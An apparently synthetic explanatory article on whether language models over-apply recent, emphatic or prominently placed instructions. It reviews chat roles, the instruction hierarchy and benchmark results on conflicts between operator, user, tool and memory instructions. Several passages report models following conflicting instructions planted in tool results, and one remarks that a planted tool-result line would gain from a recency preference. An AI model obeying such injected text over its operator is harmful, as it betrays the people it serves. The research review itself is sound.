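# Instruction salience: do language models over-apply what they were most recently told?

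## How do instructions reach a model, and when is one over-applied?

A language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it. People steer a model by putting instructions into the text it reads. The company that runs a chatbot writes some of these instructions, the user writes others, and files or web pages that the model opens may contain more. Instruction salience is how strongly an instruction stands out to the model because of its position, wording, repetition or apparent source. A model over-applies an instruction when it follows the instruction more strongly, more widely or for longer than the instruction's author intended.

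The most commonly suspected cause of over-application is an instruction's position in the text. A recency effect is a tendency to give more weight to what comes later, and a primacy effect is a tendency to give more weight to what comes first. Either could affect more than tone and style, because companies also write safety rules into this text. Developers of AI agents (models that act through software tools) also use it for in-context oversight, which means keeping an agent within bounds through rules, reminders and approval requirements that it reads along with its task.

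### From a chat to one sequence of tokens

A chat appears on screen as a series of separate messages, but the model receives it as one long input. Software first converts each message into tokens. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, describes tokens as units such as a word or a piece of a word (OpenAI, 2025). The tokens from all the messages make up the context, which is all the text a model reads before it writes its next words.

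Each message carries a chat role, a tag for its source. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a web browser. Special tokens mark these roles inside the sequence. An earlier *Model Spec*, from May 2024, shows the model sending a line of code to a Python program. The message begins with a start token and the name of the role, then further tokens introduce the recipient and the content, and a final token closes the turn.

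The application gives each message a role label, and developers can send messages labelled "assistant" that the model never wrote. The model has to learn in training what difference these labels should make. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes each new one, covers the labels and the message text together.

An operator is a company or developer that deploys a model and writes its system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation and that the user usually doesn't see. For example, a cooking site with a chat assistant might include the line "Mention our spring sale when relevant" in its system prompt. OpenAI's format would tag that line as a developer message, since OpenAI reserves the system role for itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has operators send the system prompt in a separate field from the user's messages, as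 the sample code in its *Prompting best practices* shows.

If the site keeps notes about returning visitors, such as that a visitor avoids nuts, its software adds these as text too, often near the system prompt. The visitor's messages and the model's replies follow in order. When the model looks up a recipe, the software appends the result to the conversation as a new tool message and runs the model again. The last thing the model reads before it answers can therefore be a web page that nobody at the site wrote. Prompt injection occurs when the model wrongly follows text in such a page as an instruction.

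Operators can also add reminders, which are instructions inserted or repeated partway through a conversation or task. For very long conversations, Anthropic advises developers to put reminders in the user turn, where the operator's words appear under the user's tag. For long agent tasks with Claude Fable 5.1, it instead recommends adding a system message, for that turn only, after each round of tool results to tell the model to make independent tool calls in parallel.

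Developers thus choose much of the order themselves. Anthropic tells them to put long documents near the top, above the instructions and the question, and reports that this improves performance across its models. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant information, and OpenAI notes that users may not know which parts the model can still see. If the model misses an instruction removed this way, it is because the instruction was no longer in the context, not because other text drew more of the model's attention.

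### Which instruction should win

The instruction hierarchy is the rule that when instructions conflict, a model should follow the one from the more trusted source. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built *IHEval*, a set of 3,538 test cases for this rule. They rank system messages first, then user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. They credit the idea to Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2024).

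*Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's version, the chain of command, which gives every policy and instruction a level of authority. In the October 2025 text, the Spec's fixed "root" rules come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by guidelines that even hints in the conversation can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. This is stricter than a ranking alone, because the model should not obey a command in a retrieved recipe even when no other instruction contradicts it.

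OpenAI gives a later message precedence over an earlier instruction of equal authority if the message contradicts the instruction, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for example by changing the context of the request. A visitor to the cooking site might ask for short answers, then ten minutes later ask for every step of making puff pastry. People change their minds, and a model that stuck to the first request would be a nuisance, so following the more recent instruction is not in itself an error.

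The rule has limits. When it is unclear whether a user's next message is a follow-up or a change of subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, with the time between messages as one clue. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarises the order within one level as explicit instructions before implicit ones, and only then later before earlier. On that reading, a user who has explicitly asked for short answers should keep getting them, even if the user's own messages become long and chatty.

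OpenAI published the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the preference for later messages has very probably survived. The new version does give more weight to people's intentions. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand these intentions in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version also adds a section on how to use past conversations, saved memories, files and tool results, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*.

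All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude. *Claude new constitution* introduces it and names three "principals" among whom Claude must divide its helpfulness: Anthropic, operators and end users. Anthropic may add guidelines on matters such as medical advice, and wants Claude to put these ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, though they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. This ordering places the deeper intention above the specific request, regardless of when each was given.

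### Too strong, too wide, too long

An instruction is too strong when it overrides one that should take priority. Suppose the visitor has asked for short answers and now wants to know which pan to buy for paella. The sale is relevant, and half a sentence would cover it. If the model leaves it out to keep the answer short, it lets a user's request about length override an operator's instruction, although it could easily have followed both. The instruction that is too strong isn't always the latest one. If the visitor then asks for the full paella method and gets three clipped lines, an older request has overridden a newer one of equal rank. A model's guesses about what someone wants can also be too strong. According to Cornelißen, the current Spec never lets a preference that the model has inferred from context override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

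A model can also apply an instruction too broadly when no other instruction conflicts with it. Suppose the visitor writes that an uncle has died and asks for help with a letter to the widow. Nobody has told the model not to mention the sale, so the hierarchy doesn't come into play. But the operator wrote "when relevant", and a line about discounted casserole dishes would be grossly inappropriate in that letter. This is called system-prompt bleed, when content or style from the system prompt appears in answers where it is irrelevant. A breezy kitchen tone in the letter would count too. OpenAI's norm for saved context, quoted by Cornelißen, fits this case as well. It says the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". In the Spec's own example, a user who once mentioned her pregnancy later asks for a draft message to colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the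 pregnancy.

A model over-applies an instruction when it keeps following it after the instruction has served its purpose. For example, the spring sale ends in May, but the operator forgets to edit the system prompt, and the model still advertises the sale in July even though the date is in the context. The request for short answers can also become outdated. The visitor may have made it with dough on both hands, wanting something to read at a glance, and then come back to the same chat the next day with time to read. Cornelißen also reports a norm that the model should not store a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one.

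It is hard to judge whether the letter to the widow should be short. The visitor asked for short answers and never took that back, and OpenAI's advice to lean towards earlier context supports keeping the letter short. But a condolence letter is hardly the kind of "answer" the visitor had in mind at the stove. Mowshowitz notes that the current Spec asks the model to respect both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, to cover both readings of an ambiguous one where possible, and to seek clarification as needed. A letter of ordinary length with very little comment around it would probably satisfy both readings.

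Under-application is the opposite fault, in which an instruction loses its effect while it still applies. For example, a model told to mention a sale may fail to do so forty messages later, when a visitor asks where to buy a casserole dish and the sale is still on. Persona drift is the gradual version, in which the model moves away from an assigned character or standing instruction during a conversation. Priming is an uninstructed effect of earlier text on later output, so it is neither over-application nor under-application. An hour of jokes might, for instance, make a condolence letter written later in the same chat oddly cheerful.

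### How to measure the difference

Each fault calls for its own comparison. All the rates below are shares of answers over many runs.

| Fault | Measure | On the cooking site |
|---|---|---|
| Too much strength | Compliance when the instruction comes late, minus compliance when the same instruction comes early | Answers about pans that mention the sale, with the sale line after the request for short answers and then before it |
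| Too much scope | Instructed behaviour on inputs outside the instruction's scope, minus the same behaviour without the instruction | Condolence letters that mention the sale |
| Too long a life | Instructed behaviour after the instruction should have ended, minus the same behaviour in chats that never contained it | Answers in July that mention the sale |
| Under-application | Compliance on relevant inputs early in the chat, minus compliance many messages later | Answers about pans that mention the sale at message 2 and at message 40 |

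In a hypothetical test, a model mentions the sale in 90 of 100 answers when the line about it comes late and in 60 when it comes early, a difference of 30 percentage points due to position. This gap is an error only if order should make no difference, as when the model can satisfy both an operator's rule and a user's request. When two requests from the same user conflict, the later one should take precedence, so a good model should show a large gap. The test must also keep the line in the same role, because moving it from the system prompt into a user message would change its authority as well as its position.

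As a control, Zhang and colleagues use a reference setting that merges all the instructions into a single user message, which measures how well a model does the task without a hierarchy. The aligned setting spreads compatible instructions over several roles, and the conflict setting adds an incompatible instruction of lower rank. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 91.9 in the reference setting, 91.0 in the aligned setting and 70.0 in the conflict setting. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024) scored 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0. Because its score fell even when the instructions were compatible, part of its loss came from splitting the input into roles.

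These scores are old and do not isolate recency. In most of the tasks, the lower-ranked instruction is also the later one, because system messages precede user messages and tool results come after both. A model that ignores rank would therefore fail in much the same way as one that favours later text. Zhang and colleagues also found that stricter wording shifted the results, and averaged over several degrees of strictness. A test of position should control for wording in a similar way, or it will partly measure the effect of phrasing.

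Scope is harder to score because someone has to decide which inputs fall outside it. A condolence letter is clearly outside the scope of an instruction to mention a spring sale, but a question about picnic food in April is borderline. Judges should label the inputs before they see the answers. The baseline rate without the instruction matters more for some behaviours than for others. Hardly any model would invent a spring sale, but models write some short answers unprompted, and those should not count as over-applying the visitor's request for brevity.

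Scope and life are easy to confuse, because a model that misjudges either could write a curt letter the next day. An experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time. To test scope, the experimenter can request a letter right after the plea for short answers, while the plea is still recent. To test life, they can ask an ordinary recipe question the next day, since recipes were clearly within the plea's scope.

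If the model doesn't mention the sale at message 40, the cause is also ambiguous. The instruction about the sale may have lost influence, or the model may be under-applying it because it is over-applying the request for short answers. Running the same forty messages without that request would help distinguish the two. If the model then mentions the sale, the request was too strong. Otherwise, the sale instruction has lost influence or the software has cut it from the context.

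## When two instructions conflict, does the later one win?

The later instruction sometimes wins, depending on whether the two instructions are in the same message, which model receives them and who gave them. Most tests can't separate these influences, because a system prompt comes first, carries the system role and reads like a policy all at once. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separates them with a benchmark called WhoWins, which keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only its position, its chat role or the label that names its source.

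The experiment covered 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They ranged from 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. The Qwen models ran both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The gpt-oss models always reason, so there were 26 settings in total. Code, rather than a language model, scored all 1,887,356 replies.

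### A single trial

In one trial, the model has to write a web service's reply to a request for account data, and five instructions conflict on how to name the data fields. The system message contains an operator policy that specifies camelCase and a repository setting that specifies PascalCase. A user message specifies kebab-case. The transcript then shows the model reading a configuration file that specifies SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE. The task itself comes next, followed by a saved note from an earlier session, which specifies snake_case. A reply can follow only one of these instructions, so the field names show which one the model followed.

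With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B read the file again and wrote its field names in SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE, following the tool result. That line was originally fourth of five, but the second reading returned it again, making it the newest text in the context when the model answered. One trial can't show whether the model followed the line because it was the most recent.

The full set has 1,080 scenarios, which involve choices such as which tool to call first, where to save a file, what output format to use, how to order three steps, and whether to carry out a restricted action. AI agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios. The researchers reviewed every batch and assigned each option to each source equally often, so that a model's general preference for camelCase, for example, couldn't be mistaken for a preference for operators. Unless noted otherwise, the percentages below are shares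 of "decided" replies, which followed one of the competing instructions. They exclude replies in which the model asked a question or did something nobody had requested.

### Inside one message, the first line wins

In their central comparison, Laddha and colleagues tested a user's instruction that conflicted with a saved note. In one scenario, the user asks for backticks around every value, the note specifies straight double quotes, and the task is to write the values into a configuration file. The instruction and the note both came before the task, with all three either in a single message or in separate messages. The researchers tested each layout with the instruction first and with the note first.

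When the two lines shared a message, the first one won 72 to 95% of the time, depending on the setting. When the same words came in the same order but in separate messages, the first line won only 23 to 63% of the time, and the later message won in 16 of the 26 settings. The largest drop was on Qwen3.5-9B with thinking, from 86 to 25%. Similarly, when the operator policy and the repository setting conflicted within the system message, the second of them won only 11 to 36% of the time.

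This contradicts the simple claim that models favour whatever they read last. If the operator of the cooking site added a correction at the bottom of its system prompt but forgot to delete the old rule above it, these models would probably follow the old rule.

Across separate messages, following the later line is often correct. Under OpenAI's rule, a later message overrides an earlier one of equal authority, and both lines in this test arrived under the user's tag. But the saved note is labeled as coming from an earlier session, so a careful reader might prefer the user's own line in either order. When the researchers pooled both orders in a larger set of trials, the models showed no such preference in most settings, following the user's line and the note about equally often.

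### Before or after the task

In that larger set, the conflicting instructions came from user messages, tool results and saved notes, each in a separate message, and the task's position among them varied. The later instruction won in 25 of the 26 settings. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, was almost even at 51%.

These shares can be converted into the position gap defined earlier (late compliance minus early). If a model follows the later line in a share L of conflicts, it follows an average instruction with frequency L when it comes late and 1 − L when it comes early, so the gap is 2L − 1. For Qwen3-14B without thinking, L is 0.89 and the gap is 78 percentage points. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap is about 3 points.

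The task's position helps explain why later lines did better here than in the comparison of the user's line with the note, where both lines always came before the task. Qwen3-14B without thinking followed the later line 96% of the time when it came after the task, but 75% when both lines came before. The rate fell by 17 to 29 points across all the Qwen 3 settings, and it also fell in nearly all the Qwen 3.5 settings. On gpt-oss the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Laddha and colleagues suggest that models may read a line after the task as a correction to it. People do write this way, for example when they ask for a recipe and then add that they want it in grams. If so, part of the apparent recency effect comes from a sensible reading of how people usually make requests.

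### When the earlier line comes from the operator

Under the instruction hierarchy, an operator's instruction should override a later one from a user, a tool or a saved note. The models differed greatly on this, as the last row of the table shows. Each range covers all the sizes and thinking modes in a model family.

| Share of decided replies | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line wins, both lines in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
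| First line wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later line wins, user, tool and note lines with the task in varying places | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Operator's line wins when sent first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

On Qwen 3, the operator's line did worse than other early lines. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, which probably accounts for much of its advantage. The families also differ in chat format and the software that ran them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

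The gpt-oss models often asked a question instead of acting. If every such reply counts as a loss for the operator, the operator's share falls from 76% to 51% for gpt-oss-120b and from 63% to 35% for gpt-oss-20b. This count seems harsh, since a model that asks has at least not carried out the wrong instruction.

Other models divide in a similar way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how eight models handle conflicts between system and user instructions. Some favoured the system message, some the user message, and the rest showed no preference for either. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system message.

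Laddha and colleagues also compared a real system message with the same labelled text in a user message, sending each of them first. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the operator's instruction less often when it came in the real system message, by 6 to 49 points, in all 26 settings. This surprising result may have little to do with authority, because all three chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system or developer turn, so the instruction sat beside a block of technical text. In formatting tasks, which came without such tools, no setting showed a clear drop, and on gpt-oss the real system role helped by 11 to 14 points.

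Sending the policy after the competing line helped it on both model families that allow this order (Qwen 3.5's format rejects a system message that isn't first). On Qwen 3, the operator's share rose by 20 to 48 points, though it reached a majority in only 3 of 10 settings. On gpt-oss, it rose by 12 to 20 points, to 88%. Position alone did not produce the gain on gpt-oss. When the researchers moved the same labelled text to the end as a user message, its share fell by 2 to 16 points compared with sending it first. Operators who rely on late reminders would therefore do better to send them under a role the model has learned to prioritize. On models that only favour later messages, a line planted in a tool result would get the same benefit.

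These instructions were all short, and longer text changed the results. For 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues placed each instruction inside realistic material, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. On gpt-oss, the operator's share fell by 15 to 30 points, while the later line's share in other pairs rose by 10 to 12. On Qwen, some shares rose and others fell. Results from one-line conflicts may therefore overstate how reliably models follow a rule that is one sentence among many, even models trained on the hierarchy.

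### Thinking helps with explicit rules

Thinking did not remove the preference for later messages. When the user's line and the saved note were in separate messages, thinking lowered the first line's share at all seven Qwen 3.5 sizes, for example from 57% to 36% on the 122-billion-parameter model. It raised the operator's share at four of the five Qwen 3 sizes, by up to 13 points, and lowered it at five of the seven Qwen 3.5 sizes. Only two of those five decreases held up in both halves of the scenarios. The thinking and non-thinking modes also used different sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, so thinking may not be the only cause of these changes.

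Stating in the prompt which instruction should win helped much more. In one experiment, each instruction had a priority number, and a system message told the model that lower numbers take precedence. The largest Qwen 3.5 model obeyed this rule in 76% of decided replies without thinking and in 95% with thinking. When Laddha and colleagues also counted replies that followed neither instruction as failures, the data ruled out 95% compliance in every setting, even with only two instructions to rank.

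Users would seldom learn that the instructions had conflicted, because in every setting at most 2.92% of the decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. The researchers searched the answers for fixed keywords, so they may have missed unusual phrasings. They did not search the reasoning, where a model may well have mentioned the conflict. The figure also leaves out replies in which gpt-oss asked a question instead of choosing.

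### Three or more instructions

An agent may face more than two conflicting instructions at once, and results from pairs need not predict what it will do. Laddha and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models and three instructions, A, B and C:

| Order of preference | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 50% | 20% |
| B, then A, then C | 20% | 50% |
| C, then B, then A | 30% | – |
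| C, then A, then B | – | 30% |

In two-way tests, both models follow A over B half the time and follow each of them over C 70% of the time. But when all three instructions conflict, the first model follows A half the time and B a fifth of the time, while the second does the reverse.

The researchers therefore fitted a formula to the two-way results that used only the order of the lines, and tested how well it predicted conflicts among three and five lines. They scored it on a scale from 0%, for guessing evenly, to 100%, for a forecast based on how often each source had won in each order. The formula scored 50 to 62% on Qwen 3, 5 to 50% on Qwen 3.5 and 1 to 27% on gpt-oss, so position accounts for much of what can be predicted on Qwen 3 but rather little on gpt-oss. Even the forecast that set the 100% mark named the winner in only 44 to 70% of replies. The rest depended on the scenario, the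 task's position and chance.

### Conflicts in earlier turns and in the current one

The same habit of following the latest request can be a strength or a weakness. Zhang and colleagues showed both sides with IHEval, on 13 models that are now old:

- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet
- Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each in an 8- and a 70-billion-parameter version
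- Mistral 7B and Mistral Large
- Alibaba's Qwen 2, in a 7- and a 72-billion-parameter version

In one task, the system message sets formatting rules for a two-turn conversation. Six of the models averaged 79.6 when everything in the conversation agreed with those rules. The average fell to 68.9 when the user's earlier request conflicted with the rules, and to 59.5 when the model's earlier reply did too. When the current request also conflicted, it fell to 17.7. GPT-4o, the best of the 13 models at resolving conflicts overall, dropped from 86.8 to 28.6.

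The current request clearly did the most damage. But it came on top of the earlier conflict, so the last step both placed the demand later and repeated it. The current request also concerns the answer the user is waiting for, whereas an earlier request has already been answered.

Zhang and colleagues then reversed the situation, putting the formatting rules to follow in the current turn and the conflicting instructions in the previous one. The models averaged 84.2, almost as high as the 85.9 they scored with everything in a single message. The researchers expected this, because developers usually train models to follow the newest instruction when a user changes a request. At the cooking site, such a model would switch smoothly from short answers to a full pastry recipe, but it would also readily drop the operator's rule about the spring sale if a visitor asked.

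### Many constraints in one request

One instruction can draw a model's attention away from another even when the two are compatible. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) built 24,000 requests, each with a task such as writing a story and seven constraints on things such as length, language and punctuation. They ranked the constraints by difficulty, based on how often models failed them, then varied their order. They scored each order by counting the pairs of constraints with the harder one first, subtracting the pairs with the easier one first, and dividing by the total number of pairs. The score runs from 1 (hardest to easiest) to −1 (easiest to hardest).

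Most of the six models did better with the hard constraints first. All six were small or old by current standards, and they included Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. Llama 3 8B met 53% of the constraints in the easy-to-hard order and 61% in the hard-to-easy order. Compliance with constraints on the language of the reply, which were among the hardest, rose from 28% to 67% when they moved from the end of the request towards the start, the opposite of a recency effect. Compliance with constraints on content, which were easier and moved towards the end, fell from 81% to 75%.

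Zeng and colleagues got different results when the user gave the task first and then added the constraints one message at a time, with only the final reply scored. In the easy-to-hard order, Llama 3 8B met 17% of the content constraints, down from 81% when all the constraints arrived together in that same order. Compliance with constraints on how the reply should begin or end fell from 63% to 11%. Compliance with the length constraints, which were hard and so tended to come last, rose from 28% to 63%. The later messages seem to have displaced the earlier ones. This fits the reversal that Laddha and colleagues found at message boundaries, although the constraints here did not conflict.

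### Conversations in which earlier turns still matter

Many tests of conversation would miss this fault. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, Han (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo MT-Bench, a popular two-turn test. The model averaged 7.94 out of 10 whether it saw the whole conversation or only the latest request.

Han then assembled about 1,100 conversations in which the right answer depends on several turns. In some, the user asks the model to keep information secret and later requests an email that would naturally mention it. In others, commands of different importance arrive one after another, and the model must carry out each one only if it doesn't conflict with a more important one. GPT-4o did best on six of the nine kinds of task, but on five of the nine its scores fell as the conversations grew longer. Forgetting does not seem to be the main reason. When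 Han asked GPT-4o to repeat an earlier instruction, it did so perfectly in 61% of cases, and its average score for overlap with the original wording was 0.82 out of 1.

The fault also appears in a recent model. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compares that model before and after further training. In one test conversation, a user has high blood pressure and wants to lose weight. The user later asks for a week of workouts to share with a training partner, who has asthma and wants to gain muscle. Before the further training, the model planned for the partner's muscle gain and asthma in every attempt, but never for the user's weight loss. On three items of this type, the model mentioned the crucial earlier fact in its reasoning in 18 of 24 attempts, yet never gave an acceptable answer.

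Further training raised scores on the three relevant parts of the benchmark by 6 to 14 points. Each training request was a single message, and the model earned a bonus only when it met every requirement in that message. Learning not to drop requirements apparently carried over to conversations that spread them over several turns. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested current models on 1,400 longer conversations of 50 turns each, and they still struggled to follow users' instructions reliably throughout.

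Models can also make the opposite error and return to a requirement that the user has replaced. *StateWise* (2026) describes a training method for dialogues in which constraints change. The method reduced these relapses by 8 to 22 points compared with a simpler form of training, but the trained models got worse at tasks in which constraints accumulate and all still apply. Blending their weights with those of the original model restored performance on those tasks but lost the reduction in relapses.

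A model can follow an old instruction over a newer one if the old one was mentioned more recently. In *When Context Changes* (2026), users update a preference during a dialogue, and the model must then give the current one. When the old preference came up again close to the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave it as the answer in 75.5 to 94.5% of cases. When an update to a different preference appeared nearby instead, the model gave an outdated value only 16% of the time. Some answers that gave the old preference may be defensible, since a person who brings it up again might be returning to it. Explicitly marking the mention as history cut the errors to 25.5%, so this ambiguity explains much of the effect but not all of it.

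### A late position and a late date

Text can also be recent in the sense that it carries a later date. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to rank 100 search results by relevance. They then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top result to 2025 for the last, one year apart. All seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, now ranked the "newer" passages higher. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places.

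In a separate test, the researchers presented pairs of equally relevant passages. They assigned the date 1980 to the passage a model had preferred and 2025 to the other. This reversed up to 25% of the preferences on average. Position can't explain the reversals, because the passages stayed in the same order.

The size of the effect is less certain. The top ten started with the oldest dates, so even random reshuffling would have made them look newer. Ranking the passages again with the same date on each would have shown how much of the movement came from the dates. In most cases the next ten results also became newer, which favours a real effect because random movement could have shifted them in either direction.

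Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, varied dates and position separately. They gave seven small open models a written summary and a series of measurements that supported opposite predictions about future risk. When the two sources covered different periods, the more recent one was always right, and the models followed it fairly consistently. The models were worse at discounting a source that the prompt marked as unreliable. They also generally did better when the correct source came last in the prompt, including when neither source was more recent. Date and position therefore each influenced the models, and could reinforce each other.

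These experiments show that a test of position needs to control for dates. In a saved memory file with the newest entry at the bottom, for example, a model that follows the last entry might be responding to its position or its date. The experiments don't establish that a later date gives an instruction more weight, because they concern evidence and search results, and preferring the newer of two measurements is usually wise.

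### What is known about leading closed models

WhoWins covers only open models, and Laddha and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three families they tested. Companies that host closed models may add system prompts and process the input in ways that outsiders can't see. The instructions were also short and in English, and they mostly lacked the surrounding detail of a real deployment. The contrast between Qwen and gpt-oss suggests that training can make a model much better at respecting an earlier instruction from a more trusted source. If so, closed models with thorough training of this kind should follow such instructions more reliably than Qwen did.

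Tests from 2026 support that expectation. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, 19 of them closed. In one part, a system prompt sets a rule and the user then asks for something that breaks it. GPT 5.4 kept the rule in 98.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1% and Grok 4.20 in 92.7%. Closed models averaged 88.7% and open ones 78.6%, with Qwen 3 235B at 60.4%. The leading models therefore usually keep the earlier rule when the later instruction comes from a less trusted source. GPT-4o, which scored 28.6 on IHEval's formatting task, is from an earlier generation, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

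In another part of the benchmark, the later instruction comes from a tool result and conflicts with the user's task. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted it in every case, GPT 5.4 in 97.2% of cases, and Grok 4.20 in only 61.2%. A model can therefore keep following an early rule when a later user message contradicts it, but still follow a conflicting instruction that arrives later from a tool.

Even so, McCauley and colleagues did not vary the order. In both parts, the instruction that should win comes first, so a model that favoured earlier text would also score well. Each test has only one user turn, which leaves out conflicts between two requests from the same user. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on instructions with explicit ranks. But its prompt includes the rule that the later of two equally ranked instructions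 wins, so it tests whether models can apply that rule, not what they would do without it. To measure a position effect in closed models, researchers would need to send them the same conflicting lines in both orders, both within one message and across two, as Laddha and colleagues did with open models.

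## Do emphasis, repetition and claimed authority make an instruction stronger?

Wording a rule more forcefully, repeating it, or attributing it to someone important can each increase a model's compliance, though often by less than developers hope. Strong wording and repetition can also make recent models apply the rule where it doesn't belong.

### A sentence of emphasis

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding an emphatic sentence, "You must always follow this constraint," to the system message. They combined 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as at least 10 sentences and fewer than 5. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task, then swapped the rules, which made 1,200 cases. A program checked which rule each reply followed.

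The table shows how often replies obeyed the system message's rule. The "no conflict" column shows how often the models followed a single rule when no other instruction contradicted it.

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with emphasis | Conflict, with the task in both messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 6.6% |
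| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 31.3% |

The sentence improved the scores of all six models, by about 10 points on average. When Geng and colleagues expanded the tasks and rules to roughly a hundred words each, the average gain fell to about 5 points, and Qwen did not improve. Across all the conflict conditions, the models averaged between 9.6% and 45.8%, so emphasis recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the conflict.

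*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same test for a method that edits a model's stored internal representation of the prompt to strengthen the system message and weaken the user's conflicting text. With this method, Qwen and the two Llama models followed the system's rule in 70 to 92% of cases, compared with 9 to 32% with the emphatic sentence. Without the edit, the models had evidently processed the rule but given it too little weight.

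All six models date from 2024. In the 2026 tests by McCauley and colleagues, the leading models followed a system rule more than 90% of the time, so there is much less room for emphasis to improve compliance. The sentence draws attention to the rule, but the word "always" also rules out exceptions. Printing the original rule in capitals would have isolated the effect of salience better.

### Why strong wording overshoots

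Developers of recent models mostly advise against strong wording. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did, so a prompt written to stop an older model from underusing tools may make these models overuse them. It suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

OpenAI gave similar advice about GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. *Using GPT-4.1* describes capitals, bribes and tips as generally unnecessary, and warns that the model may attend "too strictly" to existing prompts that contain them. Neither company has fully followed its own advice. OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-4.1 include "MUST", "NEVER" and one whole sentence in capitals, and Anthropic's current samples still include "DO NOT" and "NEVER". OpenAI's samples for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 no longer use such capitals, although *Using GPT-6.2*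 gives no advice about them.

The companies describe what they have observed and publish no figures for capitals alone. Their advice is compatible with *Control Illusion*, where emphasis nearly always helped, because the emphasised rule applied in every case of that test and models could not over-apply it. A test of over-application also needs cases outside the rule's scope.

An invented example shows how the same emphatic wording can help one model and harm another. Suppose the cooking site's assistant has a tool for checking stock and uses it with probability p, where log(p / (1 − p)) = r + ke. Here r is how strongly the question calls for the tool under a plain instruction, e is the emphasis (0 for plain wording, 2 for "CRITICAL" and "MUST"), and k is how strongly the model responds to emphasis. For a question about boiling an egg, r is −4 on both models. For a question about whether a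 pan is available, r is 0 on an inattentive model and 3 on an attentive one. k is 1 for the inattentive model and 2 for the attentive one.

| Model and wording | Checks stock when asked about a pan | Checks stock when asked about an egg |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive, plain | 50% | 2% |
| Inattentive, emphatic | 88% | 12% |
| Attentive, plain | 95% | 2% |
| Attentive, emphatic | 99.9% | 50% |

Emphasis raises the inattentive model's rate of useful checks by 38 points and its rate of pointless checks by 10, a trade many developers would accept. It raises the attentive model's rate of useful checks by only 5 points and its rate of pointless checks by 48. The attentive model has little to gain because it already checks the stock nearly every time it should. Even if it responded no more strongly to emphasis than the inattentive model (a k of 1), its rate of useful checks would rise by only 4 points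 and its rate of pointless checks by 10.

Strong wording can also backfire when a model takes it literally. People often write "always" to keep a model from forgetting an instruction, even when the instruction has exceptions. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than earlier models. According to its guide, a model told that it must call a tool before responding may invent the inputs or leave them empty if it lacks the information the tool needs. OpenAI recommends adding an exception that tells the model to ask the user for that information.

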